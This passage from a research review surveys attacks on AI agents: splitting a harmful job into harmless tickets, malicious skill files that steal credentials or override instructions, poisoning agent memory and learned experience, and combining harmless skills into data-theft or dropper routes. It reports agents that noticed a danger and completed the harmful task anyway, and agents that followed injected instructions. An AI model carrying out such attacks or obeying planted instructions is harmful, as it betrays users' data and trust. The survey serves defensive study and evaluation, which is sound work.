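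This comparison may not be entirely fair. Steinberg and Gal describe the single prompt as an ordinary engineering ticket that says what to build without naming a type of vulnerability. Yet in several of the refusals they reproduce, the agent objects that the request explicitly asks for a security flaw. If the single prompt disclosed the intention and the three tickets didn't, some of the difference comes from disclosure rather than splitting, which is the same ambiguity as in DecompBench.

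In the main experiment, each ticket started a new session. The agent could read the code that earlier tickets had produced but not the tickets themselves. Steinberg and Gal then repeated the test in one continuing session, so an agent working on the third ticket could see all three. The attack's success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and barely changed for the Gemini and Kimi models.

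The paper's figures suggest that memory closes at most about a third of the gap between three tickets and one prompt, not about half as the paper states. For GPT-5.3, the gap is 85.9 − 20.4 = 65.5 points, and memory removes 22.6 of them, or 35 per cent. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 20 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for GPT-5.4. On these figures, having read every piece helps, but most of the gap remains.

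### When the agent can read every step in advance

An agent that runs a skill is better placed to notice a harmful task than any of the agents above, because it loads all the instructions before it acts and could in principle work out their combined effect. MOSAIC-Bench comes close to this situation only on the third ticket, when two thirds of the work is finished.

The closest test is a small one in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The tasks in its benchmark, OS-BLIND, begin with an innocent request, and the harm comes from something the agent meets or does along the way, such as trusting a phishing email. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused some of these tasks when working alone, but carried them out when working under a planner, a second model that divided the job and handed over the parts. For 43 such tasks, Ding and colleagues joined all the planner's subtasks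 into one list and gave Claude that list instead of the original request. Harmful outcomes rose from 12 tasks (27.9 per cent) to 34 (79.1 per cent).

So the agent did worse when it had every step in front of it than when it had only a one-line request. Ding and colleagues think the list obscured the user's goal, which the model needed to know to see that something in its surroundings was wrong. They tested this by asking Claude to work out the goal from the list and write it as a request. When Claude then acted on those requests, 86.1 per cent of tasks ended in harm. Mininger and Laird's robot had the same weakness when it learned a task as bare steps.

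I would not put much weight on the size of this effect, one might say, and there are good reasons for caution.

Ding and colleagues tested only one model, and they chose the 43 tasks because the divided version had succeeded every time, which exaggerates the gap. The harm in OS-BLIND also lies in the surroundings rather than in the steps. A malicious instructor has to put at least part of the harm in the steps, where a model that reads the whole list has a better chance of finding it.

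Ding and colleagues also varied how much of the job the planner handed over at a time, using 80 tasks that had already led to harm. The planner refused 5 tasks when it gave out the work in small parts and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once. Writing out the full plan seems to make the risk easier to recognise, although the planner still did not refuse the other 65.

The timing of refusals also matters, because a skill may look harmless at first and become harmful later. When the Claude models in OS-BLIND refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered afterwards. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that some agents instead complied at first and refused partway through, so refusal rates were markedly higher over a full run than at the first step. However, those agents had received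 requests for misuse, so they had a reason to refuse from the beginning.

### Noticing the harm and going ahead anyway

Even an agent that has put the pieces together may still carry out the task. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEAM* with 600 everyday scenarios that involve no attacker. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request and each page are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

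The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models in the study made the harmful booking, or its equivalent, in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs. When the user's request included one sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1 to 22.0 per cent. The agents opened the relevant page in at least 99.3 per cent of the runs in which the task led there. The reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues examined described the conflict in their written reasoning in 50 to 87 per cent of the harmful runs, but still confirmed the booking.

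The proprietary models did far better. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, in five configurations, caused the harm in at most 3.6 per cent of runs. Three of the five achieved this partly by doing less, and completed only 24.2 to 65.5 per cent of matching tasks without the danger. By contrast, GPT-6.1-sol on its low-effort setting caused harm in 3.6 per cent of runs and completed 83.6 per cent of the safe tasks. That is the best evidence so far that an agent can connect scattered facts, act on them and remain useful. But nobody in these scenarios was trying to hide anything, and any careful assistant would know about the dangers.

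Zhou and colleagues also found that the same warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than when it appeared on a screen. Agents give a sentence more or less weight depending on where it appears, which is worrying for skills because agents treat them as instructions to follow. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks through skills, contrasts them with web pages and tool results, which agents often treat as untrusted. It found that agents seldom refused explicitly when a skill contained suspicious material, and even less often when the skill was changed in one session and the resulting harm occurred in another.

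Models notice more harm when their only job is to look for it. Steinberg and Gal gave the combined code from all three tickets to ten AI reviewers and asked for an ordinary review. The reviewers approved about a quarter of the exploitable changes on average, or 16 per cent when they could also read the rest of the application's code. Opus 4.6 missed 18 per cent of flaws as a reviewer, whereas it had built the flaw in 53 per cent of chains as an agent. When Steinberg and Gal told five reviewers to think like an attacker searching for weaknesses, their miss rates fell to between 3.0 and 17.6 per cent.

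One of the five was a small open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B, which caught 88.4 per cent of the flaws for about a tenth of a cent per review. It also wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of 608 real code changes from GitHub. If 10 of every 10,000 changes were sabotage, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 460 false alarms. No attacker had tried to get past the reviewers while they were in their attacking role, so these figures may not hold against one who does. Code reviewers can also look for known flaws listed in long public catalogues, but no comparable catalogue exists for the ways an expense procedure can go wrong.

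### Preparing the agent beforehand

Li, Yu and colleagues propose a defence, ToolShield, that tries to give the agent this kind of suspicion in advance. When somebody gives the agent a new tool, the agent reads the tool's documentation and writes test cases for ways the tool could do harm, including in combination with tools it already has. It runs the tests in an isolated environment and summarises what happened in each as a short safety lesson. It then compares each lesson with those it has already stored, and adds it, uses it to refine an old one or discards it. The stored lessons are part of the agent's context whenever it works.

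ToolShield reduced the attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk by 30 points on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved the most, from 72 to 22 per cent. On a sample of 100 tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues found that lessons protected the agent less well when they were written from the documentation alone, without running the tests. LlamaFirewall, an external guard system, lowered the rate by only 3 per cent on the same sample. The lessons also worked when one model wrote them and another used them, so a platform could prepare them once for many agents.

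How much ToolShield helps depends on the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on six smaller open models while evaluating their own rival defence in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. ToolShield reduced the average attack success rate from 84 to 55 per cent.

ToolShield appears to hinder honest users only slightly. With it, Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1 per cent of them, compared with 95.3 per cent without it. A harder test would use honest procedures, such as filing an expense report, that contain the same steps as harmful ones.

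ToolShield could run when a user installs a skill, before the skill handles any real data, and it tests combinations, which a check on single skills leaves out. But it was designed for legitimate tools that a user might misuse, and it starts from the tool's documentation, which the attacker writes when a skill is malicious.

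## How have harmful procedures entered what agents learn?

Attackers began publishing malicious skills within months of the format's release. Anyone can put a skill on a public code-hosting site, and community registries list it for others to download, usually without a security review. Harmful procedures can also reach an agent through skills that a model writes from a recording of a person or from the agent's own past runs.

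### Skills that other people wrote

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest search for malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They scanned the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed search rules for code and GPT-5.2 for prose, and 4,287 skills matched at least one. They then ran each of those skills in an isolated container containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections, file accesses and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

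The true number is higher, because each container ran for at most 60 seconds, which was too short to reveal every attack. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would mean about 80 more across all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the test. The paper doesn't give the share of those that would do harm, so the total among the candidates could be from about 240 to about 4,000.

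The 157 skills contained 632 instances of malicious techniques, which the paper calls vulnerabilities. The most common technique was downloading and running code from elsewhere (159 instances), followed by wording that steers the agent's behaviour (119) and the collection of passwords or access keys (112). Most of the skills (110) ran outside code, typically to steal credentials, without trying to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 relied on overriding those instructions, and one of these copied an outsider on every email the agent sent. A single actor had published 85 of the 157 skills, each posing as a well-known brand.

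Of the 632 vulnerabilities, 84.2 per cent were in SKILL.md files and 8.5 per cent in separate scripts. An agent reads SKILL.md as instructions, whereas a computer never executes the documentation in an ordinary software package. An attacker can therefore write the harmful step in SKILL.md and let the agent carry it out.

The figure describes only where the vulnerabilities were, not what kind they were. A SKILL.md file can contain commands as well as English sentences, and only 209 of the vulnerabilities worked by manipulating the agent through its instructions. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md files, the other 323 in those files were of different kinds, such as commands that fetch and run a program. One actor's template also produced 58.5 per cent of all the vulnerabilities. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most attackers manipulated agents through instructions, but it is a good reason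 for scanners to read SKILL.md files.

### Filling in the attacks that real collections lack

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more varied collection, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded harmless ones. They gathered 703 of the malicious skills from a public marketplace, took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners and generated the other 3,214.

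The researchers classified attacks by where the harmful part is (in code, in prose or split between the two), what harm it does and how the attacker inserts it, which gave 108 combinations. For each combination, an open model with its refusals removed wrote candidates based on documented attacks and legitimate skills. A coding agent then ran each candidate under monitoring. The researchers kept a candidate only if the intended behaviour appeared in the system records or in a second model's analysis of the run, and they allowed up to three rewrites.

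Of 3,757 candidate skills, 85.6 per cent passed a check meant to confirm that they were malicious. The rate was 94.5 per cent for attacks in code, 91.9 per cent for split attacks and 75.8 per cent for attacks in prose. These aren't attack success rates, because a prose attack also passed if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. Two reviewers checked 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed with every label.

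The 703 real skills were much less varied. Of these, 86.6 per cent delivered malware, usually by instructing the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81 per cent. Only 12 were designed to change the agent's own goals, identity or rules. The sampling may explain part of this concentration, because the researchers began with public reports of attacks and then looked for other skills by the same accounts. This lack of variety still distorts tests of defences. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, detected 87.9 per cent of the real skills but only 21.6 per cent of the full set.

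### Most of these skills contain a plainly bad step

Neither study counts skills in which every step is harmless alone, but such skills are probably a small minority of the confirmed cases. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 118 of the 157 skills ran outside code or injected commands. Installing malware is harmful whatever the other steps do, so a check that reads one step at a time could in principle catch it. The confirmed cases are therefore weak evidence about procedures that a malicious instructor builds entirely from harmless steps.

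The rate of 0.16 per cent does not show whether compositional harm is common or rare. The researchers ran only the skills that matched a suspicious pattern, and confirmed only those that visibly misbehaved. A harmful procedure made of ordinary office steps might not match any pattern, and they would then have classed it as likely benign, along with the other 94,093 skills they never ran.

In a closer match to this report's subject, Liu and colleagues found that 58 of the 157 skills both collected credentials and sent data to an outside server. Legitimate software also does each of these things. The odds that a skill sent data out were 2.24 times as high if it also collected credentials. Liu and colleagues argue that the combination reveals an intent that neither behavior reveals alone.

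That is best treated as a hypothesis. The association has a p-value of 0.020, but a correction for all 91 pairs of patterns would require about 0.0005. More importantly, every skill in the comparison was malicious. Learning whether the pair separates malicious skills from honest ones would require counting how often honest skills contain it too.

The other near case is the split attacks in MalSkillBench, where the prose instructs the agent to prepare something that a script later uses, and neither half has to look fully malicious. The pipeline produced 568 working examples, so agents do carry out harm divided this way. But a model wrote the examples on request, and the harms are familiar ones, such as credential theft and ransomware. A reviewer who read the prose and the script together would have a good chance of recognizing their purpose.

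### Recorded demonstrations

No one seems to have published a measurement of an attack through a recorded human demonstration, though a limited search could have missed one. This is weak evidence that recording is safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic released their recording features only in June and July 2026. Attackers may also have had little reason to try, since someone who can write a skill file by hand doesn't need to record one.

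The closest evidence comes from systems that write skills from records of agents' runs. As with a screen recording, a model reads a record of how a task was done and decides which parts to keep. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked two such systems. SkillClaw uses sessions from many users to update a skill they all share. Trace2Skill has models analyse individual runs and then merges the lessons. The attacker could contribute a few records but couldn't see the others or edit the skill.

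Each batch contained 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them from the attacker. The attacker's records presented a harmful action as necessary for the task. The action was sending out confidential data, deleting source files, fetching software from an untrusted source or switching off safety checks. It ended up in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw (91.0 per cent) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5 per cent). On SkillClaw, the rate varied with the model that wrote the skill, from 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models.

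These figures describe only the text of the skills. The researchers never had an agent carry out the harmful actions, and they had turned off SkillClaw's two optional quality checks. The attack may also be fragile. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried it 18 times in a preliminary test for *SkillPoison* and never got the complete harmful behaviour into a skill. However, they were introducing a rival attack, and this attack did better in their main comparison.

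The harmful action reached the skill far more often when more of the records were malicious. It did so in 5 of 25 trials with one malicious record among the 30, in 21 with two, and in all 25 with three. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can treat a single odd record as an accident, whereas several that agree look like experience worth keeping.

A product that turns one recording into one skill lacks this protection because it has no other records to compare, and the instructor supplies all of the evidence. But a person can read the draft before anyone uses it, and SkillClaw's shared updates don't guarantee such a review. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether the review makes up for the missing comparison.

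Each of the four harmful actions was also bad on its own. The study shows that a model will write a bad step into a skill if the records make the step look useful, but it does not show what happens when no single step is bad.

### Procedures that agents write from their own runs

Some agents save procedures without being asked. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe how Hermes, an open-source agent, does this. When Hermes finishes a task, it judges whether the run contained something reusable, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user. If so, it writes the steps into a skill, and nothing inspects the content first. Hermes may later refine the skill, treating any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step gains credibility each time it runs without an error.

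The attacker in the MPBench benchmark can't access the agent's memory directly and can only plant material where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, a document or a tool's output. In the tests aimed at skills, the agent Hermes stored the attacker's procedure in 58.33 per cent of cases. The procedure then influenced a later session in 61.67 per cent of those cases, so about 36 per cent of all attempts succeeded at both stages. These results cover only one agent running on one model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which presents another system that compiles skills from past runs, also includes in its threat model an attacker who makes a harmful procedure look successful.

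*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent has stored something harmful. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and each task runs in a new session. The attacker places a harmful instruction in one tool result in an early session and does nothing more, while the agent continues with ordinary work. The researchers ran the sequences with five memory systems, which differ in how they condense, link and look up what the agent has seen.

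In the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, GPT-5.6-Luna later carried out the instruction at least once in 14.5 to 45.7 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the instruction for each system, the range rose to between 30.1 and 71.0 per cent. The differences came mostly from how often a system retrieved the instruction and how often the agent then followed it. Storage explains little of the variation, since four of the five systems kept at least part of the original instruction in more than 97 per cent of runs.

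The instruction also spread to other memory entries. An agent that acts on a harmful memory may save a record of doing so, and later retrieve the instruction from that record. With the refined instructions and a memory system called A-MEM, 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved harmful material got at least some of it from entries the agent had written or changed after the first exposure. Deleting the original entry would often leave these entries in place.

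A long history of harmless conversation weakened the attack. When the agent's memory already held about 50 earlier conversations and the tasks came from several kinds of work, the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks with any system, and never with the system called Letta. But because each run included many tasks, 45.2 per cent of runs with a system called Memora still included at least one harmful action.

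MemoryDojo follows a single instruction that is harmful on its face, so it measures persistence better than it measures concealment.

### When every experience is genuine

An agent can also learn something harmful from experiences that are all true. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, separate this from cruder kinds of attack. Suppose an agent that files expenses ought to learn that claims need a manager's approval unless they are very small. An attacker who wants it to skip approval altogether could corrupt three different things:

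- **What the agent stores.** The attacker writes "claims don't need approval" directly into its memory.
- **The evidence it learns from.** The attacker adds invented records of claims that went through without approval, and the agent draws the false conclusion itself.
- **The scope of the lesson.** Every record is genuine, but the history no longer makes clear that the rule covered only small claims, so the agent applies it to large ones.

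A filter for false or malicious content could catch the first two cases but not the third, in which each record is accurate and each action was correct at the time. The benchmark adds two more attacks that use only genuine experiences. One changes which experiences the agent keeps from a fixed set, and the other changes the order in which it learns from them.

The researchers built 1,016 scenarios, each with a clean version and a poisoned version, and turned them into 1,891 test items. They counted an item only if the model answered it correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory, so a failure with the poisoned memory couldn't be due to a lack of ability. For items that models answered in their own words, the table shows how often the poisoned memory led to the answer the attacker wanted.

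| Model | Stored content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.8% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.0% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.8% | 49.1% | 67.5% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.2% | 68.1% | 68.6% | 80.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.7% | 44.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.0% | 25.2% | 52.9% | 66.0% | 43.2% |

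The attacks in the last three columns contained no false records and still succeeded in 43 to 91 per cent of cases. For Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing among genuine experiences worked more often than writing the bad rule into memory. That comparison is rough because each column uses a different set of questions.

In a further test of the scope attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the poisoned memory behaved correctly on 99.4 per cent of questions within the lesson's proper scope, but on only 26.7 per cent of those outside it. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 100 and 52 per cent. Someone who tested such a procedure before trusting it, but only on the kind of task it came from, would find almost nothing wrong.

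When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the full set of experiences, including those the attacker had discarded, correct behaviour rose from 28.8 to 96.2 per cent. The full set contained more evidence as well as more balanced evidence, so balance alone may not explain the improvement.

MemForm has clear limits as a guide to real products. The models said what they would do instead of acting through tools, and each scenario was written around one tempting wrong choice. Pan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can influence which experiences an agent keeps, or their order, which is possible only in some systems.

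Two other studies measured the effect on completed tasks. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents solutions that were correct for unusual problems but used methods that fail on ordinary ones. An agent built on GPT-5.4 turned these solutions into general rules, and its accuracy fell from 98.9 to 28.6 per cent in mathematics and from 93.1 to 69.4 per cent in medicine. On tasks with tools, it still got 96.5 per cent right but took about three steps per task, up from little more than one. However, the material was partly false, because each solution came with an invented warning about the terrible results of doing anything else.

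*SkillPoison* applies the idea to skills, and is the closest of these experiments to a harmful whole made of harmless parts. The attacker could only choose which 15 successful, verified runs the system learned from and attach notes explaining why they had succeeded. It could not alter the runs themselves. The resulting skills applied a sound rule in cases where it didn't hold. Across three kinds of task and two skill-writing systems, the attack success rate ranged from 17.86 to 95.71 per cent, though the abstract gives only the highest figure.

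On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut one system's accuracy from 94 to 24 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the attacker's notes and kept the genuine runs, accuracy was 96 per cent, so the runs alone did no damage on this test. A system that ignored such notes would have stopped the attack here without judging any of the runs. On programming tasks the notes made almost no difference, but the attack had lowered accuracy by less than 10 points to begin with. In every setting, the attack only produced wrong answers, rather than a harmful procedure such as one that pays the wrong person.

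## How often do separately harmless skills combine into a risk?

The malicious skills found so far provide little evidence about harm that appears only when skills are combined. Wang and colleagues, who devised the example of the file reader and the network helper, tried to measure that risk directly. They used a program called SkillReact to check 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, first one at a time and then in pairs.

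### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

SkillReact searches each skill's code and prose for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, making outgoing network connections, accepting incoming ones, starting programs, using credentials, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and gathering details about the computer. It then checks these against the ten forbidden combinations. The combination in the file-reader example counts as possible data theft. Another combination, of making outgoing connections, writing files and starting programs, counts as a possible "dropper", which downloads a program and runs it.

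When checked alone, 869 skills (57.2 per cent) failed because they matched a forbidden combination. The other 651 can form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact pooled the capabilities of each pair and flagged 47,075 pairs (22.25 per cent).

The rate is high mostly because one flagged combination, reading files and making outgoing connections, is so common. Seven in ten of the 1,520 skills can make outgoing connections and nearly half can read files, so pairing an expense tracker with a messaging tool is enough to trigger a flag. This combination appears in 71.6 per cent of the flagged pairs, and without it the rate would fall to 12.46 per cent.

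The capability labels are also unreliable. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 of the skills, it agreed with SkillReact about file reading barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Agreement about outgoing connections was higher, at 0.50. Wang and colleagues therefore treat 22.25 per cent as an upper bound for their scanner rather than the share of pairs that are dangerous.

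The count also excludes more than four fifths of the about 1.15 million pairs that the full set of 1,520 skills can form, because at least one skill in each of those pairs had already failed alone. Many of the skills that failed are probably ordinary software, such as expense tools. The 22.25 per cent therefore applies to pairs of the less capable skills.

### How many of the flags are real?

Wang and colleagues audited 200 "hits", 20 for each forbidden combination, to find out how many flags deserved attention. A hit is one pair of skills matching one combination, so a pair that matches three combinations produces three hits. Two language models, Claude and Codex, judged whether both skills really had the capabilities and whether the harm was plausible. One person then read both verdicts and made the final decision.

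The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting each combination by how common it is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2 per cent of all hits are valid, with an interval from 11.3 to 27.4 per cent.

It would be easy to read this as the share of skill pairs that are risky, but it is a share of hits, and only flagged pairs have any. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits between them. Getting from hits to pairs takes a further assumption:

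- 78,878 × 0.182 gives about 14,356 valid hits. If each belonged to a different pair, 14,356 / 211,575 = 6.8 per cent of pairs would be risky, which is the most that this estimate allows.
- If flagged pairs are valid as often as hits are, the share of risky pairs is 22.25 per cent × 0.182, or about 4 per cent. That is roughly 8,600 pairs.
- If the valid hits cluster in pairs that match several combinations, the true share could be lower than 4 per cent.

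The overall estimate of 18.2 per cent is fragile. The data-theft combination carries 42.7 per cent of the weight, but the auditor examined only 20 of its hits and accepted two. Accepting one more would have raised the estimate to 20.3 per cent. The auditor also upheld the two models in all 159 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, or the auditor may have deferred to them after seeing their matching verdicts.

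Even if only 4% of pairs are risky, many people can be affected, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. A user who picked 20 of the 651 skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky. Real users don't pick at random, however. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 5,106 real installation lists from public code repositories, 4,342 of which contain at least two skills. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. Two such skills probably have similar capabilities, so combining them adds little. But some projects copy whole collections of as many as 1,382 skills, and a set that large probably contains every capability on SkillReact's list. Yan and colleagues studied whether similar skills interfere with each other, not security, so running SkillReact's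 rules on their lists would give a much better idea of how many users are exposed.

### Do the skills cause the harm, or does the model?

Wang and colleagues tested whether models would use a risky pair of skills. They ran the models in Claude Code with its safety confirmations switched off, gave them the text of two skills that together made a dropper, and explicitly asked them to download a program and run it. The researchers recorded which tool calls the models issued, but not whether the download succeeded.

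In 39 trials covering 13 pairs of skills that shared one popular note-taking skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to download the program and run it 36 times, and tried only the download three times. The researchers then repeated the test with three of the pairs in a cleaner set-up, with nine trials per model. Haiku tried both steps every time. Claude Opus 4.7 tried only the download in eight trials and refused in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

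An earlier batch of trials suggests that this ranking of models by caution isn't stable. In those trials, the researchers supplied sketches of the capabilities instead of real skill files, and covered three kinds of harm and three ways of asking. Sonnet attempted the forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials, Haiku in 4 and an older Opus model in 3. Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on how it receives the material.

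Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave six models from other companies the same harmful request and changed only the installed skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with the dropper pair. So the dropper pair did not make these models more likely to agree, and having any skills installed seems to have made them less likely to.

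Combinations could still matter. The request spelled out the harm, so the models had nothing to piece together. The six models in the control could also only reply in text, so a capability that a skill provides could not have affected the result. In the earlier trials, the agent had a command line, which can download and run a program without any skill. The control tested whether a risky pair makes a model more willing to do harm, but not whether the pair makes harm possible for an agent that would otherwise lack the means.

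*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that came closer to testing that. An agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked it only to check her messages and handle what was needed, but the inbox contained a hostile email asking for confidential figures, and the agent sent them. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent declined.

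Here nobody with authority over the agent asked for the harm, and the second skill provided the way to send the figures out. But this was a single case with one model, and the hostile email named the sending skill. With that skill removed, the agent may have declined because the email referred to a missing skill, rather than because it had no other way to send the figures. The two controls suggest that installed skills matter little when a user openly requests something the agent can already do, and matter more when the harm requires an action that only a skill makes possible.

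### Combinations that researchers have made work

The email case comes from a larger search. Li, Fu and colleagues examined 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean after its own security review. Their program, KnotScryer, links two skills only if four conditions hold:

- The first skill's output is of a type that the second can use.
- The agent can see that output.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input.
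- The skills' own files contain evidence for these claims.

KnotScryer then found 612 routes by which private data or untrusted content could reach a dangerous operation. The researchers tested each one by placing hostile content where the first skill would read it and giving the agent an ordinary task. Across three agent programs and three models, an average of 79.2 per cent of the routes led to the harm within two attempts.

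For comparison, Li, Fu and colleagues matched skills by risk labels alone. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, this produced 829,462 links, while KnotScryer found 13 routes. They tested 500 of the links with one model and the three agent programs, and only 16.5 per cent of the runs led to harm. *SkillProbe* (2026) had already used roughly the same method to count 75,373 risky links among popular ClawHub skills. Every skill in its high-risk group was linked to every other, so the links don't show users which pairs to avoid.

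Li, Fu and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that label matching is imprecise, but the same numbers also imply that KnotScryer misses nearly all working combinations. The success rate for label matching varied from 1.6 to 40.8 per cent between agent programs. Even the lowest rate would mean about 13,000 working links in the subset where KnotScryer found 13 routes. Some links join the same two skills, so there are fewer distinct pairs than links, but this can't explain such a large gap. The 612 routes are best read as a list of combinations that usually work, not as an estimate of how many exist. Li, Fu and colleagues don't claim to have found them all.

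Whether a skill counts as clean also depends on which scanner checked it. A separate scanner from Cisco, which examines one skill at a time, labelled every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 routes. It flagged at least one skill in 522 routes, and its labels were incomplete for the other six. A stricter check of single skills would therefore have given some warning about most of these routes, though it would not have shown how the skills connect.

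*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer dangerous combinations, confirming only two among 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. One could let hostile text in an old conversation trigger unauthorised Slack messages, and the other could disclose an access token. None of the four skills involved had failed a check on its own. The researchers tried each attack 12 times on each of two models. The first attack succeeded twice on GPT-5.2-Codex and seven times on GLM-5, and the second succeeded five times on GPT-5.2-Codex and six times on GLM-5.

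The studies therefore put the rate at about one pair in 25 (Wang and colleagues, after the audit), one route for every 150,000 possible pairs (Li, Fu and colleagues) and one in 630,000 (Gandhi and colleagues). Wang and colleagues counted pairs with the ingredients for a plausible harm, whereas the others required a specific route that their program could trace through the skills' files. Differences between the collections can't explain so wide a spread. Neither of the studies with the lower rates reported a measure of how many real combinations the program missed.

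### Scenarios built to test the agent

Xie and colleagues (2026) approached the problem from the other end with SCR-Bench, a set of scenarios in which they could observe whether harm occurred. They write the risk of a path, meaning a particular sequence of skills, as

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given context and q is the probability that taking it leads to harm. If an agent takes a path in one task out of 50 and half of those tasks go wrong, r is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. For N paths with an average risk of r, the chance that at least one goes wrong is roughly 1 − (1 − r)^N. With r at 0.01 and 190 paths, one for each pair among 20 skills, this comes to 85 per cent. Xie and colleagues offer the second formula only as rough accounting. It treats paths as independent, whereas a cautious model might refuse all of them.

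The benchmark covers three mechanisms, and the table gives the average share of trials that ended in harm.

| Mechanism | Without the combination | With it | Range across models, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 0 to 1.4% | 33.6% | 0 to 91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2 to 100% |
| Authorization confusion | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3 to 88.4% |

In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a device or an account, and another skill acts on it. Xie and colleagues ran 150 cases on nine models, testing each skill alone and both together. They counted a case as a success only if the second skill acted on the same target the first had found. An agent with one skill could hardly meet that condition, so the near-zero results for single skills largely follow from how success was defined.

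The rate of harm varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 caused the harm in 91.5 per cent of trials and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5 per cent, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 4.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. For both Opus models, the rate with two skills was no higher than with the second skill alone. The same combination can therefore be dangerous with one model and nearly harmless with another, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they kept the request the same and changed the model.

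Trust transfer occurs when an agent relies on one skill's judgement of another. In the test, a skill that appears to carry out security reviews endorses a harmful skill, and the researchers record whether the agent then installs it. Without the endorsement, four of the five models never installed the harmful skill in 401 trials each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro installed it in 5.5 per cent of trials. With the endorsement, Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it every time, Gemini in 97.8 per cent of trials and GPT-5.4 in 96.5 per cent. Opus 4.6 installed it least often, in 25.2 per cent.

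This is the largest effect in the benchmark, and the comparison is well controlled because only the endorsement changes. However, one of the skills is itself harmful and the other wrongly describes it as safe, so the result is better evidence about false assurances than about harmless skills combining into a risk. It should worry anyone whose agent stops checking a skill once a registry labels it "clean".

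Authorization confusion is when an agent mistakes advice for permission. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases about matters such as privacy, finance and staffing. They approved 15.7 per cent of the requests when the context contained unrelated material, and 27.0 per cent when it contained an ordinary description of a related task. When an advisory skill also gave a strong assessment without authorising anything, they approved 34.0 per cent.

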